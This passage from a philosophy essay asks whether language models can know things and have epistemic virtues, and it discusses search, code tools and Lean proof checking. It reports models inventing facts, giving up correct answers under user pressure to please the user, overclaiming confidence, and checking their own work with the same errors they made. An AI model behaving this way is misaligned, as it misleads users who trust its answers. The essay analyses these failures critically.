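However, how a model acquired a habit doesn't settle what motive it has now. A father may teach his daughter to admit ignorance by praising her whenever she does it, and she may grow up to care about the truth. Zharov needs evidence about what the training produced. He expects a trained model to repeat only the patterns it has learned, whereas a virtuous person applies the principle behind a virtue in situations that nobody prepared her for. Researchers can test this, and the results on abstention are mixed. Models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty for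 mistakes rose, but not nearly often enough.

When a user points out a mistake, the model corrects itself and perhaps apologises, but the next user who asks the same question is just as likely to get the mistake. Zharov thinks a responsible thinker would learn from the error, and he compares the model's responsibility to a thermostat's. The comparison fits weights that don't change between conversations, but it fits a single run less well, because a run can stick to a correction for many messages.

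It is also doubtful that knowledge requires this kind of responsibility. A woman with severe amnesia may forget every correction by evening and repeat the same mistakes the next day. If she learned the capital of Latvia before her illness and still remembers it, she knows it.

Woodruff and Hewitt (2026), in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion to Zharov's with a different argument. They argue that what models produce isn't knowledge because it lacks reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. They draw partly on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who distinguishes fast automatic processes, the capacity for deliberate reasoning, and a reflective level that governs when and how to use that capacity. Woodruff and Hewitt hold that models are strong in the first two, for example at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses,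 but that reflective control remains distinctively human. They propose that AI systems should support people's inquiries without claiming any authority of their own.

Reflective regulation comes in degrees, and a model has a little of it if it declines to answer a question because it doesn't recognise the name. Resistance to revision presumably means holding on to a claim when someone applies pressure without offering evidence. It can't simply mean stubbornness, because good thinkers revise their beliefs when they get new evidence.

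Normative commitment is harder to find in a model. Woodruff and Hewitt also draw on Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to call something knowledge is to place it in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe takes on a duty to defend the claim or withdraw it. A model can do either, but it is unclear what would oblige it to. Still, this kind of commitment seems to belong more to asserting than to knowing. A hermit who never tells anyone which mushrooms are poisonous may still know which ones are, though he has made no commitment to anyone.

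### Flattery and invented support

Zharov also accuses models of vices. He considers them intellectually dishonest because they invent facts, lacking in courage because they give way to users who insist on something false, and lacking in humility because they sound as sure about a rare medical procedure as about the capital of France.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, attributes such behaviour to training on human ratings, arguing that raters prefer helpful and confident answers to admissions of ignorance. In one example from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, it apologised and agreed. In another example, a user asked for code that used a "hypothetical" library called FastJSON. It was reasonable for the model to write the code, since the user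 had called the library hypothetical, but the model also claimed, with no basis, that the library was much faster than the standard one.

DeVilling goes too far in saying that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters sometimes notice falsehoods, and developers also train models on answers that a program checks. A better point concerns the difference between calibration and humility. Suppose a model has 70 per cent confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, users who trust it will be wrong 15 times without any warning. DeVilling proposes comparing how confident an answer sounds with how much evidence supports it:

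Φ = expressed confidence ÷ support from evidence

A value near 1 means the two match, and a much higher value means the model is overclaiming. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the support.

Overclaiming and flattery are faults in what a speaker tells other people, and a speaker with these faults can still know the truth, as a politician who says whatever pleases the audience can. A critic who uses a model's flattery as evidence that it doesn't know something must therefore show that the model's belief changed along with its answer.

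Xu and colleagues found that models give up correct answers under pressure, but that result doesn't separate flattery from other causes. A person who gives in when everyone else agrees on a wrong answer may trust others too much rather than want to please them. Dies and colleagues came closer to isolating flattery by having a user disagree with the model, but they compared stable beliefs with fragile ones.

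We would learn more by comparing how a model responds to objections when its answer is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a user says "I don't think that's right" after 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, and the model changes 40 of the correct ones and 45 of the incorrect ones. It is then responding almost entirely to the objection rather than to whether the objection is justified. If it changes only 5 of the correct ones and 45 of the incorrect ones, the objection has probably led it to check its answer, as an open-minded person would. The same number of corrected mistakes could therefore reflect a virtue in one model and a vice in another.

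Talk of vices also causes a difficulty for Zharov. If a virtue requires a motive, a vice may require one too, and a model with no motives would then be neither honest nor dishonest. If a vice is only a bad disposition, Zharov needs to explain why a virtue can't be only a good one. He could answer that some vices are the absence of a motive, as carelessness is the absence of care. That answer works quite well for inventing facts, but less well for flattery, which we usually think of as an attempt to please.

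### Virtues without felt motives

One reply to the critics is to define the virtues by their function. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* takes this view of truthfulness, humility and the readiness to revise beliefs. On this view, an agent that reliably behaves in these ways performs the same function as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states. Similarly, Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, expects that algorithms could outdo people in fairness and visual accuracy, while people will probably remain ahead in creativity and intellectual autonomy.

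This reply changes Zagzebski's condition instead of meeting it, because it keeps the success and the characteristic behaviour but drops the motive. The result may still be a good theory of knowledge, but it is hard to distinguish from virtue reliabilism. If open-mindedness is only a stable disposition that helps to reach the truth, it is a competence much like good memory.

Ohlhorst openly makes a change of this kind in *Virtues for AI*. He thinks many existing AI systems can't have responsibilist virtues in the full sense, which requires an agent to weigh reasons before deciding. But he borrows a weaker notion from Sosa, who treats some character traits as auxiliary virtues that enable other abilities to work. Curiosity, for example, doesn't produce true beliefs directly, but it may lead someone to climb a mountain from which she can see something new. Ohlhorst suggests that a plug-in that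 made ChatGPT check its drafts against Wikipedia gave it a habit of this sort, though he says this has nothing to do with responsible agency.

*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* argues that a competent AI system needs both reliabilist and responsibilist virtues. It relies on psychology's distinction between Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and Type 2 thinking, which is slow and controlled. Reliabilist virtues are the excellent working of Type 1 processes, such as recognising a face, while responsibilist virtues are the excellent working of Type 2 processes, such as solving problems, investigating and monitoring other processes. A thinker with only reliabilist virtues is confined to situations where its automatic processes are reliable, and it passively takes in whatever information arrives. A thinker with only responsibilist virtues would have to sort through raw perceptual data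 before it could do anything else.

The abstract compares statistical models to Type 1 thinking and rule-based programs to Type 2. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer don't fit neatly into either type, because they work through problems step by step and sometimes correct themselves. They may not do this excellently, however. In Althoubi's comparisons, reasoning made the remaining errors more alike, and AbstentionBench found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

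The dual-virtue proposal gives developers a sensible aim, but it doesn't meet Zagzebski's standard either. Ohlhorst, who developed the underlying theory for people, unites the two kinds of virtue through the cognitive processes behind them, not through a norm at which both aim. A slow process could therefore work excellently without any love of truth. Even if a competent system needs both kinds of virtue, it may not need both to know a particular fact.

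Post-training is a more promising way to meet the motive condition. Zagzebski conceded to Alston that her theory's structure doesn't require motives to be emotions. It does require a disposition directed at the truth that explains why the believer acted as she did. Training on checked answers could in principle produce such a disposition, for instance one that makes a model recheck a doubtful step because rechecking leads to correct answers. To distinguish it from a disposition to please, researchers would have to test whether the model still checks its work when a listener would prefer the wrong answer. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes the honesty and truthfulness of leading models as still somewhat limited and brittle, which suggests that any such disposition is weak.

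Schuurman would say that the virtue in such a model belongs to its programmers. In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, he uses the term "virtue-by-proxy" for the way virtuous programmers can design a system to act in accordance with virtue although it can't be virtuous itself. But if a disposition in the model explains its behaviour, it doesn't belong to the people who put it there, just as a daughter's honesty doesn't belong to the father who praised it.

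It is still unclear whether a disposition without feeling is a motive. Zagzebski suspects that a full theory of motivation will show that motives are emotions. If she is right, post-training would have to give a model an emotion directed at the truth, and testing its answers alone wouldn't be enough to establish that it had one.

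## Models with search, code and proof checkers

If Kazakhstan renamed its capital after a model's training text ended, the model couldn't know this without tools, however much it cared about the truth. A model connected to a search engine can look it up. Many current systems use search, and some also run code or send mathematical proofs to a checking program. Each tool changes the process that produces the answer, so a reliabilist has to judge the new process separately. The tools also make it less obvious who the knower is.

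### What each addition lets in, and which errors still pass

When a system uses search, it sends out a query and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt without checking whether they are true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes some typical failures. An out-of-date index returns an old record, a document split into chunks supplies only half a record, and a search that matches wording returns a passage that only resembles the answer.

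Search can raise a model's average accuracy a lot and leave some answers as bad as before. Suppose a model answering from memory is right about rarely mentioned people 40 per cent of the time. Search finds a good source for 80 per cent of them, and the model reads a good source correctly 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rises to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent, but this average doesn't usefully describe the reliability of any single answer. For the birthplace of the clockmaker Johan Brandt, the better figure is 95 per cent if search found the parish register and 40 per cent if it found nothing.

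A model with a code tool writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output or error message goes back into the prompt. If the task is to add 48,317 and 25,694, the computer does the addition. If the program crashes or fails a test, the model can revise it. But a faulty program can run without errors and pass its tests. One that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year will pass tests on 2023, 2024 and 2028 but get 2100 wrong.

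A proof checker is much stricter. It tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so it rejects a bad argument even when the conclusion is right. It can't test whether the formal statement expresses the claim the mathematician had in mind.

### Inherited constraint and live correction

Reynolds offers a general account of why such additions help with some questions and not others. An output is "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model without such additions has only the answerability it inherits from its training text. For example, historians corrected each other's mistakes about the Battle of Hastings, the corrections shaped later texts, and those texts shaped the model's weights. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Training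 on text doesn't guarantee it, because if propagandists revised their texts only to make them more persuasive, a model trained on those texts inherits nothing from corrections against the facts.

Live answerability requires some way for a new discrepancy to affect the answer. If Kazakhstan renames its capital again, a model's fixed weights will not reflect the change, but the model can find the new name through search once somebody updates the pages it retrieves. Search also makes the model's belief about the capital more sensitive in Nozick's sense, because if the belief were false, the search would probably return another name.

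A system needs more than access to the facts before it can correct itself. Reynolds lists five conditions for what the paper calls corrective control:

1. Information about the relevant fact reaches the system.
2. The system can register a mismatch against some standard.
3. The check doesn't just repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch.
4. The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The system can improve its output in time.

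A thermometer with a separate monitor that raises correct alerts, all of which people ignore, meets the first four and fails the fifth.

The third condition matters most for models that check their own work. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 are right. A second run of the same model approves all the right ones, but also 540 of the 900 wrong ones (60 per cent) because it makes the same mistakes. About 16 per cent of the 640 approved proofs are then right. If a checker approved the 100 right proofs and only one wrong one, the figure would be 99 per cent. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring how often a checker repeats the model's errors and how often it interferes with correct answers.

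Reynolds thinks training on checked answers gives a model a better inheritance than training on people's approval. But the finished model gets no live correction from this training, because the checker stops running when training ends. A user's correction lasts for the conversation, or longer if the system saves it to a memory file that later conversations load.

The account predicts that each addition will help only with tasks that need what it supplies. Reynolds proposes testing this with one set of medical questions about recommendations in published guidelines and another set that requires a current measurement from a particular patient. Search should help mainly with the first set and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If search alone helped about equally with both, that would count against the account.

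I expect the prediction to come true, but it isn't a very severe test, because a much simpler theory, that tools help by supplying relevant information, predicts the same pattern. Reynolds admits this and sets a harder standard, that the theory must predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a rival specified in advance. The paper reports no such results from real systems. If the theory met this standard, reliabilists would gain a principled way to choose process types. They could classify an answer by which sources and checks were active, for example as "answering from retrieved guidelines", before finding out whether it was right.

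### What Lean guarantees

Reynolds notes that mathematics is a special case, because a formal check can correct mistakes without contact with the outside world. Lean is the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Formal proofs used to take a lot of labour. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

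A small program called the kernel does the final check on every proof. If the kernel and the computer work properly, any theorem whose proof the kernel accepts follows from the axioms. The writer's motives make no difference, so a system with no concern for truth could still get a valid proof accepted.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena Project, sets out four questions to ask before relying on a proof checked in Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, lists them: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files against these questions. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

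Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

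An expert would immediately spot an error in a short formal statement, but errors are harder to spot when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and about 5,600 lines define its terms. In Xena Project's view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable because a garbled version of such an intricate theorem would probably be false, and so unprovable, but the evidence is indirect.

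The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, and so did an older version of an independent checker called nanoda. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura 2026) that the proof exploited a different bug in each program. His team posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

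In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several more faults in Lean's kernel, all of which the independent checker nanoda had caught. People had gone looking for those faults, so this doesn't show how often a second checker catches an error in an ordinary proof that the kernel missed. It does show that the two programs make different mistakes, as Reynolds's third condition requires.

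Lean now also comes with a kernel called con-leche, which has its own proof of consistency. The official kernel checks that proof, which is a little circular. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that the compiler could still have bugs. Still, a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

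### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on the same construction.

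Withdrawals count only the errors that somebody has found, so the withdrawal rate of 0.4 per cent (3 out of 722) is not the model's error rate. People had had one day to read hundreds of papers, one of them 199 pages long. All three withdrawals came from one mistake. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Nobody outside the company can tell how many wrong proofs the model wrote that were not in the release.

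None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. We would hope for this if checked proofs are more reliable, but it is hardly evidence that they are, because about 55 per cent of all the manuscripts had no Lean code either. The reason to trust the checked proofs more is how Lean works.

The Lean code accompanying a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main result. Xena Project found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't even state the main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. By mid-November, people hadn't yet worked through all four questions for many of the other papers, though Xena Project saw no reason to expect failures.

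### A checked proof and an unchecked one

Suppose a model proves two theorems correctly, and Lean has checked and accepted one proof but has not checked the other. A process reliabilist judges the unchecked proof by how often the model's proofs of that difficulty are right, a rate nobody has measured for the October manuscripts. For the checked proof, the rate is close to 100 per cent, provided that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

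However, the check makes the model's belief more reliable only if the belief depends on the check. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. If someone formalises a proof a month after the model wrote it, mathematicians gain a better reason to accept the theorem, but the model formed its belief the same way it would have without the check. If Lean runs while the model works and the model abandons whatever Lean rejects, the belief does depend on the check.

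A true theorem could not have been false, so to test whether a model's belief in it is safe, we have to consider what else the model might have come to believe in the same way. A sign error could have led it to a false claim. Without a check, the mistake could have gone unnoticed, and the withdrawn manuscripts show that such mistakes happen. Lean would have reported it as an error. The model's belief is true whether or not the proof was checked, but it is clearly safe only if it was.

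A proof checker such as Lean makes less difference for virtue reliabilists. A proof that is right because the model reasons well is the model's achievement whether or not anyone checks it, just as an archer's shot doesn't become more skilful when a judge measures where it landed. Lean does exclude one kind of luck, though, because it rejects a proof in which two sign errors cancel out and leave a true conclusion. It can also help with reflective knowledge, since it gives the model an assessment of its proof that doesn't come from the weights that produced the proof.

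### Who knows the theorem

The knower might be the model, the model together with its tools, or only the people who use them. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for counting tools as part of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has a failing memory and writes everything down in a notebook, including the address of a museum. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts it without question.

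A web page that a model finds once and never sees again doesn't play this role. A memory file that the system loads in every conversation comes much closer. Lean is more like a habit of checking one's work than like a notebook. If the model uses it routinely, it could be part of the system in that sense.

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto already has beliefs before his notebook is counted as part of his mind. If a model has no beliefs, it is hard to see how adding Lean, which has none either, would create any. Reynolds follows Clark and Chalmers in treating a model and its tools as one unit, but says that the unit need not be a cognitive subject. A system could then be excellent at correcting itself without anyone in it knowing anything. Reynolds counts a checker or reviewer as part of the unit only while it can still affect the output, since otherwise the resources of all human science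 could count as part of every chatbot.

Another worry is that the checker, rather than the model, earns the credit. In the example with 1,000 proofs, 10 per cent of the model's proofs were correct, and the strict checker raised this to 99 per cent among those it accepted by rejecting nearly all the incorrect ones. The checker deserves the credit for that improvement, but it didn't find any of the proofs. A program that typed random symbols into Lean would be just as well protected from error, yet it would almost never prove anything interesting. The model's ability explains why there was a correct proof to accept, and that seems enough for at least partial credit. If the knower is the whole system, including the checker, we don't have to divide the credit.

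When a model finds the capital of Kazakhstan by search, it is less clear that the model deserves credit for the right answer. Like Morris asking the way to the Sears Tower, it deserves credit mostly for picking a sensible source.

Those who think only the users know may regard the model as an instrument. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists can't justify relying on deep learning, the technology behind language models, in the way they justify relying on instruments. We can trust a thermometer because a physical process connects it to the temperature, and a computer simulation because we know the principles it applies. Neither reason applies to a neural network, since nobody can state the general rules it has learned. Duede doesn't think a good test record is enough, because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently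 in use. He also rejects the comparison to a human expert, because experts are reliable partly through having good reasons for what they claim. He concludes that trust in these models needs a new kind of justification.

This argument is about users' reasons for trusting a model. A process reliabilist can accept it and still hold that the model's own belief is justified, since a process can be reliable even if nobody can show that it is.

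A proof checker such as Lean largely removes the problem for users. Lean applies known rules, so it is the kind of instrument whose reliability Duede thinks we can justify. Duede also grants that a model's opacity doesn't matter when people can verify its output independently. A mathematician who has read the formal statement carefully and run the checkers can know that the theorem is true without following the proof or knowing how the model found it, though she may not understand *why* it is true.

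When a company takes responsibility for a set of results, this doesn't mean that it knows them to be true. A publisher can take responsibility for a chemistry textbook even if nobody in the firm knows any chemistry. The same applies to OpenAI, whose spokesperson said of an earlier set of results, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

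If only people can know the theorem, then nobody knew it from the time Lean accepted the proof until someone first opened the file. That is correct if the model, like a thermometer, registers information without believing anything. But if the model believes the theorem because Lean accepted the proof, an externalist will find it hard to say what else the model would need in order to know it.
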